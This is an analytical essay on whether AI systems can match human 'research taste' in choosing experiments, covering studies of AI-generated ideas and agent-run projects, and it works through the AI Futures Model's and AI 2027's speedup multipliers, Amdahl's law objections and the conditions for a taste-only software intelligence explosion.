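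*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar finding from a larger dataset. Small models with this kind of training matched or beat frontier models. The paper suggests using such predictions to train AI researchers, but doesn't measure how much the predictions would help someone choose ideas.

Past experiments supply checkable answers for training taste, at least on narrow questions such as which method scores higher. This partly addresses the earlier worry that taste would improve slowly for lack of such answers. On these questions, training on the right data seems to have mattered more than model size. If this holds more widely, taste is more likely to improve in jumps than at a steady rate.

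### Producing ideas

Choosing good experiments also depends on having good ideas for them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. The reviewers rated ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than the researchers' own, but slightly less feasible.

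In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three authors had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, either from a person or from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet system. When reviewers judged the finished work, scores fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared. Reviewers had apparently overrated the AI's ideas when they saw only the proposals. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that judges only proposals, including the one by Baig and colleagues.

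In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, picked from a set of 40, in the first selection round for projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The selectors didn't know that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 proposals and the other came last. The better one was therefore about as good as a typical proposal from a professional researcher, but people had helped choose which AI-written proposals to enter.

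### Steering a project

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on real sessions in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed AI models the work up to each one, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

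Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. The test favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time.

If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would beat the researchers' decisions more than half the time only if over two thirds of those decisions were detours. This seems unlikely for good researchers. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, and it suggests that they are improving. It covers small, frequent decisions within a session, so we can't infer from it how well a model would choose a research direction.

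Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

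They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done almost all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. They had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.

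The agents also handled criticism badly. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft and raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims, when they should have reconsidered the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The study covered only two questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, so we can't estimate from it how often agents would fail. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same mistakes. In the AI Futures Model's terms, the agents had plenty of throughput but poor taste. They were weak at interpreting results and deciding when to abandon an approach, which tests based on pairs of proposals don't cover.

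### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict arises because some tests measure how well a model matches experts' preferences, while others measure how well it predicts results. Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong, and those in the study by Wen and colleagues predicted results no better than chance. An AI that predicted results perfectly might therefore often disagree with experts and get a low score on a benchmark like that of Baig and colleagues. A model trained to imitate experts could score well on such a benchmark but predict results poorly.

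Producing ideas is a different skill from judging them. A model that is good at spotting weak proposals may still produce none worth running. A system can write many ideas, and a few good ones are enough if someone can identify them.

A long project is also harder than any single decision in it. Suppose a project involves 20 important decisions and a bad choice on any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each decision right 90% of the time would complete 12% of such projects. So an AI could make good suggestions in Anthropic's test and still fail the projects set by Kirgis and colleagues.

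Whether an AI can check its progress against a score also matters. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

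The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A developer of *TASTE* expects companies to keep improving AI's taste on problems with clear scores, but is unsure how much of this will carry over to problems without them. Research on software efficiency probably includes both kinds of problem. Researchers can measure whether an algorithm saves computation, but a decision to spend six months on a new kind of architecture is much harder to score.

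### From accuracy to value per experiment

None of these results can serve as a value for taste in the AI Futures Model, because the share of pairs an AI judges correctly doesn't determine how much value it gets from each experiment.

Suppose a company can run only one experiment from each pair. How much it gains from a better judge depends on how much the two experiments differ in value. The table shows the average value of the chosen experiments, where choosing at random scores 1, assuming the judge is equally accurate on every pair.

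| Value of the better experiment relative to the worse | Judge with 60% accuracy | Judge with 77% accuracy | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 2 times | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| 100 times | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.98 |

A more accurate judge hardly helps if the experiments in each pair are almost equally valuable. But if one is worth ten times as much as the other, a judge that is right 77% of the time gets about 24% more value than one that is right 60% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. The less accurate judge could be more useful if it errs only on close pairs and the other sometimes rejects a breakthrough.

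Even a perfect judge choosing from pairs can at most double the value obtained by random choice, because the better of two experiments is worth at most twice their average. In the model, the best researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median. To beat random choice by that ratio, a judge would need at least four candidates for every experiment run. The median researcher also chooses better than at random, so matching the best researcher would take even more candidates, or better ideas to begin with. Tests that use pairs therefore don't measure most of the difference between the best and the median researcher.

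The model of research progress also needs a slope for taste, meaning how much taste improves as effective compute grows. One score from one AI model can't provide this, but Anthropic's test has scores from successive models, which allow a tentative estimate. If the quality of suggestions follows a bell curve, going from 51% to 64% is an improvement of about 0.47 standard deviations. Forethought estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, or by a factor of about 2.6 in five months, which makes the slope about 1.1 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

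This slope is close to the AI Futures Model's 1.35, but the agreement means little. The standard deviation here measures variation among single suggestions, rather than among researchers as in the AI Futures Model. If researchers' average quality varies half as much as single suggestions do, the same data give a slope of 2.3. The two win rates are also uncertain by several percentage points each, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much effective compute separates the two AI models.

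### A test that would measure taste

The comparison of researchers on equal compute, described earlier, could also include AI models. Median researchers, the company's best researchers and several generations of AI models would choose experiments for problems such as reaching a given level of performance with less training compute. The same coding agent would implement everyone's experiments. Participants would see each result before choosing the next experiment, so the test would also measure how well they interpret results.

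Scores should be measured in experiments, because progress usually slows as a project goes on. The testers would record how far the median researcher gets after each experiment, then find how many experiments the median researcher needs to match another participant's result. If progress grows with the square root of the number of experiments, the median researcher would need 44% more experiments to match someone who gets 20% further, so that person has a taste of 1.44. Comparing only the final results would give 1.2.

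The number of problems the test needs depends on how much luck affects results. Suppose luck typically changes a project's result by a factor of two, measured in equivalent experiments. The test would then need about 50 problems to clearly distinguish the median researcher from one who is a standard deviation better, with a taste of 1.53. It would need about a hundred to distinguish the assumed slope from a slope half as steep, using two AI models with a tenfold difference in effective compute. AI models could work on that many problems if a company provided the chips, but the human comparison would also take months of its researchers' time.

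Among existing tests, METR's RE-Bench comes closest to measuring research judgement. It compares AI agents and human experts on seven machine learning problems under time limits, but its scores reflect both good choices and fast engineering. After the AI Futures Model came out, Kwa called for experiments on research taste and said he and a colleague were thinking about how to run them.

A company could start with a test that uses its own records and requires no new experiments. It could show researchers and AI models descriptions of experiments it has already run, including the failures, and ask which tenth they would have chosen. It could then use the known results to measure the value of each selection. The company would have to use experiments that were not in the models' training data. The test would also underestimate anyone whose main strength is producing new ideas, because it can't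 give credit for an experiment that nobody at the company thought of.

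## Whether quality and throughput can simply be multiplied

A company that had measured research taste accurately would still need to know how taste affects its pace of research. The AI Futures Model multiplies taste by experiment throughput, so in the model, choosing experiments that are N times as valuable makes research N times as fast, whether the company runs ten experiments a week or ten thousand. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already made this claim in April 2025 and said it holds regardless of the rest of the research process.

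Quality and throughput can be multiplied to give research progress only if they don't affect each other and nothing else limits progress. Critics have mostly disputed the second condition, but the first is doubtful too.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about how much a whole job gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the job runs s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

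speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

However large s is, the speedup stays below 1/(1−p). Some sceptics conclude that if AI can't help with a task that takes up 10% of researchers' time, research can't become more than ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland respond by imagining an AI that chooses experiments far better than people do but is worse at carrying them out. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't shorten it. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two. But if the AI picks experiments that are five times as valuable, the company makes five times the progress with the same number of experiments. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, and better choices reduce the work needed.

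In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman calls this answer flawed. Making a new AI model also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each activity. Newman adds that engineers who optimise a system often run into Amdahl's law at speedups as small as twofold, while AI 2027 has speedups of up to 2,000-fold.

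Who is right depends on the kind of work left over. Some work comes with each experiment, such as writing its code, and a company that needs fewer experiments has less of it to do. Other work comes with each improvement regardless of the number of experiments, such as building a new evaluation or training the next model. Suppose an improvement takes 90 days of experiments and 10 days of this second kind of work. If experiments become ten times as valuable, the improvement takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speedup of 5.3 instead of 10. Even perfect taste couldn't bring the speedup above 10, because the 10 days of other work would remain.

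The formula for research effort leaves out this other work, although the AI Futures Model has accounted for the training part since August 2026.

One example in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* divides research into 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely helps with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays as slow as before, so research can speed up at most 100-fold. A reply pointed out that AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher works thirty times as fast as the best people. Even if it were no more skilled than they are at those ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit to 3,000-fold.

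Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that each AI 2027 milestone should refer to the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that can't do some necessary part of the research hasn't reached the milestone. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research once AI had reached each milestone. But Newman noted that AI may take longer to reach such demanding milestones, so the disagreement moved from how large the speedups would be to when they would happen.

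Newman still found the largest speedups hard to accept, because even minor obstacles would prevent them. Under the formula, research can go 250 times as fast only if work that AI can't speed up took less than 0.4% of the original time. For a speedup of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%. If AI could instead do that work thirty times as fast, the limits would rise to 12% and 1.5%.

Nobody knows the true shares. Newman had found no public list of everything that goes into making a new AI model, and asked for one. Lifland thought such a list mattered less, because research taste is one fairly general skill that doesn't depend on many separate activities. He would also treat data collection separately from the speedup in research. That makes it easier to defend multiplying quality by throughput, but a 250-fold speedup in research would then not mean that AI systems improve 250 times as fast.

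One commenter thought the argument should be about compute. If somebody copied the thousand best mathematicians a billion times each and ran the copies a thousand times as fast, pure mathematics would presumably speed up more than a thousandfold, even though it also consists of many different activities. AI research differs because it needs experiments. The commenter guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses compute ten times as well as the median employee. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would then use compute a hundred times as well as the best employee. The AI Futures Model puts the ratio between the best and the median at 3.7 instead of ten, which would make the AI only 14 times as good as the best employee. Once AI can do all the work, the speedup depends more on this ratio than on Amdahl's law.

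### A simulation with a pool of experiments

The simulation Lifland programmed in early 2024 shows how taste could produce such gains. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has an expected effect on algorithmic efficiency and a number of weeks for each step: designing the experiment, designing and writing the software, running it and analysing the results. The simulation draws all these values from lognormal distributions.

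Ten research teams work through the pool of experiments, each running at most three at once. When a team with taste T is free to start another experiment, it draws T candidates at random and picks the one with the highest value per week of the team's own working time. Once the team has analysed the result, algorithmic efficiency rises, AI becomes more capable, and every later step except running the experiment gets faster.

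Here T is a number of candidates, so a taste of 2 doesn't automatically double the value of an experiment. To see what it does achieve, suppose for now that all experiments take equally long. Let each one's value be e^(σZ), where Z follows a standard bell curve and σ sets how much experiments differ. With a σ of 1, an experiment one standard deviation above the typical one is worth 2.7 times as much, and with a σ of 2 it is worth 7.4 times as much. On average, the better of two random experiments is worth

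2Φ(σ/√2)

times as much as a single random one, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

The formula has a factor of 2 because each of the two candidates contributes its value only when it beats the other. Weighting experiments by their value shifts the bell curve of Z upwards by σ, so a draw from the shifted curve beats a draw from the original one with probability Φ(σ/√2).

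When σ is 1, σ/√2 is 0.71, Φ is 0.76 and the gain is 1.52. When σ is 2, the gain is 1.84. The gains from more candidates have no such simple formula, but numerical integration gives them.

| Spread of values, σ | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.21 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 3.29 | 6.74 |

Selecting experiments well matters more when their values differ more. If all experiments were equally valuable, taste would be useless, and if a few were worth vastly more than the rest, the gain from selection would approach T. The AI Futures Model puts the ratio between the best and the median researcher at 3.7. To get 3.7 times the value of a random choice, a team needs about twelve candidates if σ is 1, but only four or five if σ is 2. A researcher's taste score therefore depends on the field as well as on the researcher. The same person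 could score high in a field full of surprises and low in one where most experiments bring small, similar gains.

The table also assumes that teams always recognise their best candidate. A team that makes mistakes gains less, as it would if experiments varied less in value. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of the true values, it gains as much as a perfect judge would with half the σ. With ten candidates and a σ of 2, that lowers the gain from 6.74 to 3.41. A team can therefore improve its taste by judging candidates better or by having more to choose from, but the simulation includes only the second.

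The five current and former employees of AI companies whose estimates AI 2027 used disagreed about how much real experiments differ in value. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the interviews in full. One researcher thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a small number worth far more than the rest. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of candidate experiments multiplies the value of the best one by roughly the same factor, however many there already are. Another said that skill at choosing experiments has an upper limit because experimental data are noisy, and that many people are already very good at it.

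### Taste that changes throughput

The simulation also violates the assumption that taste does not affect throughput. A team that ranks candidate experiments by value per week of work prefers quick ones, so better taste lets it finish more experiments.

If value and working time vary independently, each with a σ of 1, a team with a taste of 2 gets 1.38 times the value from each experiment, slightly less than if it ranked experiments by value alone. But its experiments take 62% as much working time, so it completes 1.62 times as many, and its progress more than doubles.

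| What limits the team | How it ranks candidates | Value per experiment | Number of experiments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own working time | Value per week of work | 1.38 | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Time or chips for running experiments | Value per week of work | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Either | Value alone | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.52 |

The second row is closer to the situation after AI has taken over coding, when working time hardly matters and runs take up most of the schedule. Lifland left run time out of the ranking because adding it to working time made the results worse, though he noted that it should ideally count. Because the ranking ignores run time, teams in the simulation keep choosing experiments that save labour they no longer need to save. A sensible team would switch to ranking by value per hour of chip time, and could again get more than 1.52. Either way, the benefit of a given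 level of taste depends on what limits throughput, so one fixed multiplier can't be right both before and after AI automates coding.

In a finite pool, teams with good taste also use up the best experiments first. With a σ of 1 and equal working times, a team with a taste of 2 collects about 65% of the pool's total value by the time it has run half of the experiments. Its next choice is then worth only 1.06 times the pool's original average, down from 1.52 at the start, even though its taste hasn't changed.

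In the AI Futures Model, the parameter β is supposed to account for this by making improvements harder to find as software efficiency rises, however the company achieved that efficiency. In the pool, the value of the remaining experiments depends on how the earlier ones were chosen. A team choosing at random would have to run 65% of the experiments to collect the same value as the careful team, but those remaining would on average be as good as the original ones. The careful team has more experiments left, but they are worth on average about 0.69 times as much as the original ones. If research resembles such a pool, a taste multiplier measured early in a field's history overstates what the same taste would achieve later.

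The pseudocode never adds experiments to the pool. In real research, discoveries lead to new experiments, so the pool would shrink more slowly and might even grow.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

AI 2027 multiplied far more than two numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher could each speed up research. They guessed a range for each speedup and combined the ranges in a simulation. The speedups listed for the researcher were in addition to the coder's.

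| Factor | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips flexibly between projects | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Wasting less: debugging, stopping runs early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity among copies | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better taste from more researchers | – | 2 to 8 |
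| Better taste from better researchers | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| Speedup already achieved by the coder | – | 5 |
| Total | 5.8 | 417 |

If a company today gave its most important team all of its chips instead of a fifth, the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding were almost instant, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and might go five times as fast.

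For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded the estimated speedup down from 5.8 to 5. They had left out the coder's help with choosing experiments, which would have raised the estimate, but they knew that the same method gave an implausible result for the next milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is less optimistic about speedups before full automation. In the worked example of throughput, 900 times the coding labour gives only 2.9 times the throughput.

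Kokotajlo and Lifland felt that 417 was too high for the superhuman AI researcher, so they tried two other methods. In one, they started from the estimate that researchers who worked 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress 7 times as fast. They multiplied this 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and by somewhere between 0.25 and 0.95 for lack of diversity, which gave a result of 26.

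The other method started from the five employees' direct estimate of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it, because the question covered all AI progress and only about half of that comes from software. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 and got 24. They were surprised by how close the two results were, and adopted 25.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker than it looks. Both use the same 2.5, so only the remaining factors, about 10 in each case, could have differed. The first method reaches 10 only after a penalty for lack of diversity roughly halves it. The second method has no such penalty. The employees had imagined copies of everyone at their company, which would preserve the company's diversity, whereas superhuman AI researchers would mostly be copies of one another. Applying the same penalty would lower the second method's result from 24 to about 12.

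For the next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate on taste alone. From their survey, they had estimated that the best human researchers are 3.25 times better than the median at choosing experiments. The gap between this AI and the best human is twice as large as that gap, so they squared 3.25 to get a little over 10, then multiplied the earlier 25 by 10 to get 250. They multiplied that by 8 to reach 2,000 for an AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task.

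This step depends entirely on multiplying quality by throughput. The new AI works no faster than its predecessor and runs no more copies, so all of the tenfold gain comes from getting more out of each experiment. Squaring also magnifies any error in the survey's answer. The speedup would be 100 instead of 250 if the true ratio were 2, and almost 1,000 with the survey's 6.25 for overall research ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred 3.25 because at that point engineering would probably no longer limit research.

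### Why long lists of factors give high totals

Two improvements can overlap by saving the same compute, and multiplying their speedups then overstates the total. Suppose 40% of a company's compute goes to runs that fail because of bugs. Catching every bug beforehand would save all of that compute and make research 1.67 times as fast. Watching the runs and stopping the failed ones a quarter of the way through would save 30% of the company's compute, for a speedup of 1.43. Multiplying the two speedups gives 2.4, but doing both would still give only 1.67, because a company that has caught every bug has no failed runs to stop.

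AI 2027's list of factors for the superhuman AI researcher could easily count some gains more than once. Running smaller experiments and stopping them at the right time both depend partly on taste, which already appears twice in the list. If each of the eight factors multiplied to get 417 were 42% too high, the correct product would be 25. An overestimate of that size is easy to make when guessing a factor, and hard to notice until someone multiplies the guesses.

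The five employees' estimates are less convincing as direct evidence of overlap than they seem. Their estimates for separate factors multiplied to about 14, while their direct estimates averaged about 5. But the individual answers that Forethought published show that only three of the five gave numbers for all four factors (eliminating bugs, designing experiments better, running smaller ones and prioritising resources). The table gives the product of these numbers, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

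| Researcher | Four factors multiplied | Direct estimate for overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Third | 2,800 | 20 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 3 to 10 |

The first researcher's answers are consistent, and the fifth's differ in the opposite direction. The third researcher's product is enormous, mainly because they guessed that better prioritisation could speed up a project 10- to 100-fold. If Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the ranges in the same way, leaving out the third researcher lowers the two averages from 14 and 5 to about 3.7 and 3.5, so almost the entire gap between the averages comes from that researcher's answers.

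The questions also differed in scope. Unless a researcher said otherwise, the answers for separate factors covered only the experimental parts of a project. If experiments took 86% of a project's time and became 14 times as fast, and nothing else changed, the whole project would go 5 times as fast. But in the scenario the AI workers also think and write 30 times as fast, so the rest of the project would speed up too. This difference in scope can explain the gap only if something else, such as collecting data from the physical world, kept the rest of the work slow.

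The AI Futures Model has the advantage of using two factors instead of eight, which leaves less room for overlap. Overlap is still possible because the model's numbers come from asking people. Someone who guesses how fast research would go with unlimited coders may imagine the coders running many small tests to find out which idea deserves a big one. Their guess would then already include a gain from better selection, which the model would count again when taste improved.

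### Taste as a stock

Throughput can affect taste as well. Sourbut, the commenter quoted earlier, compares taste to a stock of capital that grows with every experiment researchers observe and loses value as they forget things and the research frontier moves on. On this account, running more experiments now helps researchers make better choices later, though Sourbut still considers compute and taste very close to direct multipliers.

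A simple equation shows how much this matters:

yearly change in taste = e × experiments observed − δ × taste

Here e is how much researchers learn from each experiment, and δ is the share of their taste that goes out of date each year. Taste settles at e × experiments ÷ δ, where gains and losses balance. If δ were constant, running twice as many experiments would eventually double taste, and research effort would quadruple. Multiplying current taste by future throughput would then badly underestimate progress.

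But δ isn't constant if taste goes out of date because the frontier moves. A company that runs twice as many experiments also moves the frontier twice as fast. If δ rises in proportion to the pace of progress, doubling the number of experiments doubles both the gain and the loss of taste, so taste stays where it was. Quality and throughput can then be multiplied, at least once taste has reached a steady level. The only way to raise taste permanently is to learn more from each experiment, which Sourbut considers very difficult for human teams.

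AI might find it easier to learn to choose experiments well, because every copy of a system could learn from all of a large company's experiments, while a human researcher can follow only a small part of them. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Sourbut named three possible ways for AI to make better choices: observing many more experiments, learning more from each one, and reasoning at great length from weak taste. He expected very diminishing returns from the third. He also suggested that AI could absorb existing taste from research logs and interviews with researchers, although this would help only until the research frontier moves on.

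The table of candidates is relevant to the third source because one way to reason longer is to think of more experiments before picking one. If the values of experiments followed a normal distribution, the gain would grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of candidates, and longer reasoning would soon add little. With lognormal values, the gain grows faster than the logarithm. How much AI can gain by thinking therefore depends on how rare and how valuable the best experiments are.

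In the AI Futures Model, an AI system's research taste depends only on effective compute, so a new AI has better taste even in an area where its company has run hardly any experiments. On Sourbut's account, such an AI would be good at choosing among the kinds of experiments run last year but would have to build up its taste for this year's.

### Cheaper experiments and more thought

A good researcher can also learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, which saves compute. It is unclear whether this saving counts as taste or as throughput, and the choice changes the model's result. Kokotajlo and Lifland at one point describe tenfold better taste as needing a tenth of the resources for the same progress. This makes research ten times as fast if the saving counts as taste. If it counts as compute instead, it raises throughput only as much as having ten times the chips would, which is a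 factor of 2.5 in the worked example.

The right figure depends on how the researcher saves compute. If they need a tenth as many experiments, they also need a tenth of the coding and analysis, so a factor of ten is fair. If they instead make each experiment ten times smaller, they still have to design, code and analyse just as many, so the lower figure is more appropriate.

Shrinking experiments also has limits. A researcher interviewed by Forethought said that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that ran only tiny experiments could therefore reject the ideas that would matter most at the frontier. The researcher thought that choosing the scale of experiments carefully can get around part of this problem.

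More labour can also improve taste. With thirty times as many researchers, a company can put thirty times as much thought into each experiment, checking whether it tests the right hypothesis, looking for confounders and arguing about what the result means. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this alone would improve taste 2- to 8-fold. The AI Futures Model averages taste over people and AI systems, so running more copies of the same AI leaves taste unchanged. One interviewed researcher's gut reaction was that near-optimal design of experiments wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers already do, in which case leaving out this effect would matter little.

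Higher throughput can also make the choice of experiments worse, because a company that runs ten experiments at once has to choose all ten before it sees any results. The throughput formula's discount on extra compute accounts for some of this loss. But the discount is the same however good the company's researchers are, while the loss is greater for researchers who learn more from each result.

### When all the researchers are copies

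Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the blind spots that AI copies share to reduce the speedup by at most a fifth when AI only writes code, because human colleagues can still bring a different perspective. They feared a loss of up to three quarters once AI does all the research.

The best-of-ten example shows why diversity matters more for selection. Suppose the values of experiments have a σ of 1 and ten independent researchers each propose one. The best proposal is worth 3.41 times the average. Now suppose ten copies of one researcher make the proposals, and the logarithms of their values have a correlation of 0.75 because the copies tend to be right or wrong together. Selection can only exploit the differences between the proposals, so the best is worth 1.99 times the average, the same as for independent proposals with a σ of 0.5. That is over 40% less than with independent researchers, even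 though each copy is as good on its own as each of them. If the proposals were perfectly correlated, choosing among ten copies' proposals would be no better than taking one copy's.

The AI Futures Model's formulas have no separate term for this loss of diversity. An AI that scores 3.7 counts the same as a staff of different people who each score 3.7. However, one researcher interviewed by Forethought thought that sharing the same weights might help AI workers coordinate. A company could restore some diversity by training several different AI systems, but the compute for that would have to come from its experiments or its largest training run.

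## When better experiment selection makes progress accelerate

Once AI does all of a company's research, progress speeds up if AI gets better at research faster than improvements get harder to find, and slows down otherwise.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a company that has a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though real software would reach physical limits first.

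In this example, better software means more researchers. The AI Futures Model has an equivalent case in which the number of researchers doesn't matter and they only get better at choosing experiments.

### The taste-only singularity

Suppose a company has fully automated its research, and its coding labour, experiment compute and training compute all stay fixed. Experiment throughput is then constant, and effective compute rises only as fast as software efficiency, S. Because an AI's taste grows as effective compute to the power m, taste is now proportional to S^m. Putting this into the growth equation gives

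growth rate of S ∝ S^m × S^(−β) = S^(m−β)

If m is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates even without more chips or faster coding. The developers call this a taste-only singularity because the formula would reach infinity in finite time. If m is smaller than β, growth slows.

The developers describe the strength of the effect by how long successive doublings of AI R&D uplift take. With throughput fixed, uplift is proportional to taste, so doubling it requires S to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m), which is about 16 at Lifland's median m of 0.248. During the next doubling, S again grows 16-fold, but at every stage its growth rate is 2^((m−β)/m) times what it was at the same stage of the previous doubling. The time needed changes by the inverse of that factor. If b is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before,

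b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The developers use the same formula. Lifland's median β in December 2025 was 0.315, which gives b = 1.2. At that median, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the last, so there would be no taste-only singularity.

But the median is fairly close to the threshold. The table shows how b depends on how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments, assuming the best researcher's taste is 3.7 times the median researcher's.

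| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase in effective compute | m | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (Redwood Research's estimate) | 0.22 | 1.34 |
| 1.35 (Lifland's median) | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 3.4 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

An improvement rate of 1.7 standard deviations instead of 1.35 would be enough to reach the threshold, and so would the best researcher having 5.3 times the median taste instead of 3.7. The evidence for the 1.35 and 3.7 estimates is too weak to rule out either higher value.

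The developers' simulations draw each parameter from a range of plausible values. In December 2025, b was below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. In the model behind AI 2027, b was about 0.7, so its median forecast was based on an acceleration that is fairly unlikely under the newer model. These values of b ignore the upper limit on taste, which would slow progress somewhat.

AI 2027 used a different parameter, r, the number of times uplift doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the newer model, doubling total research doubles S about 1/β times, and each doubling of S doubles taste m times. So r equals m/β, and b is 2^(1/r − 1). An r of 2 gives a b of 0.7, the value in AI 2027. The newer model's median corresponds to an r of 0.79.

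### Fast takeoff without a singularity

Progress can still be fast when b is above 1. At Lifland's median values, the growth rate is proportional to S^(−0.067), so it halves only after software efficiency has risen about 31,000-fold. If full automation has already made research several times as fast, most of that speed lasts through a very large improvement in AI.

Suppose the first doubling of uplift after full automation takes three months. A superintelligent AI researcher, with a taste of about 50, is 3.8 doublings beyond the best human researcher.

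| b | Time to a superintelligent AI researcher | Time until uplift is a thousand times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 1.0 | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 15 months | 6.5 years |

Raising b from AI 2027's 0.7 to the newer median of 1.2 only doubles the time to a superintelligent AI researcher, the same effect as doubling the length of the first doubling. Whether there is a singularity matters much more later, when a b below 1 fits all the remaining doublings into a short period. The table has no row below 0.5 because b can't go lower while β is positive. The developers consider this a small limitation, since at 0.5 the infinite series takes only twice as long as its first doubling.

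In practice a company would also keep buying chips. More training compute improves AI taste, and more experiment compute raises throughput. If both kinds of compute grow steadily, the growth rate of S approaches

(m × growth rate of training compute + growth rate of throughput) ÷ (β − m)

Suppose compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 0.96. In the worked example of throughput, this alone makes throughput grow at a rate of about 0.39. With human researchers, whose taste doesn't improve, software efficiency would settle at a growth rate of 0.39 ÷ 0.315, or about 3.5-fold a year. With AI researchers, the rate would be 0.63 ÷ 0.067, or about 12,000-fold a year. The growth rate would take several years to climb that far from today's level, and growth in compute or taste would probably slow first. But close to the threshold, a modest supply of new chips can produce much of the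 acceleration that a singularity would.

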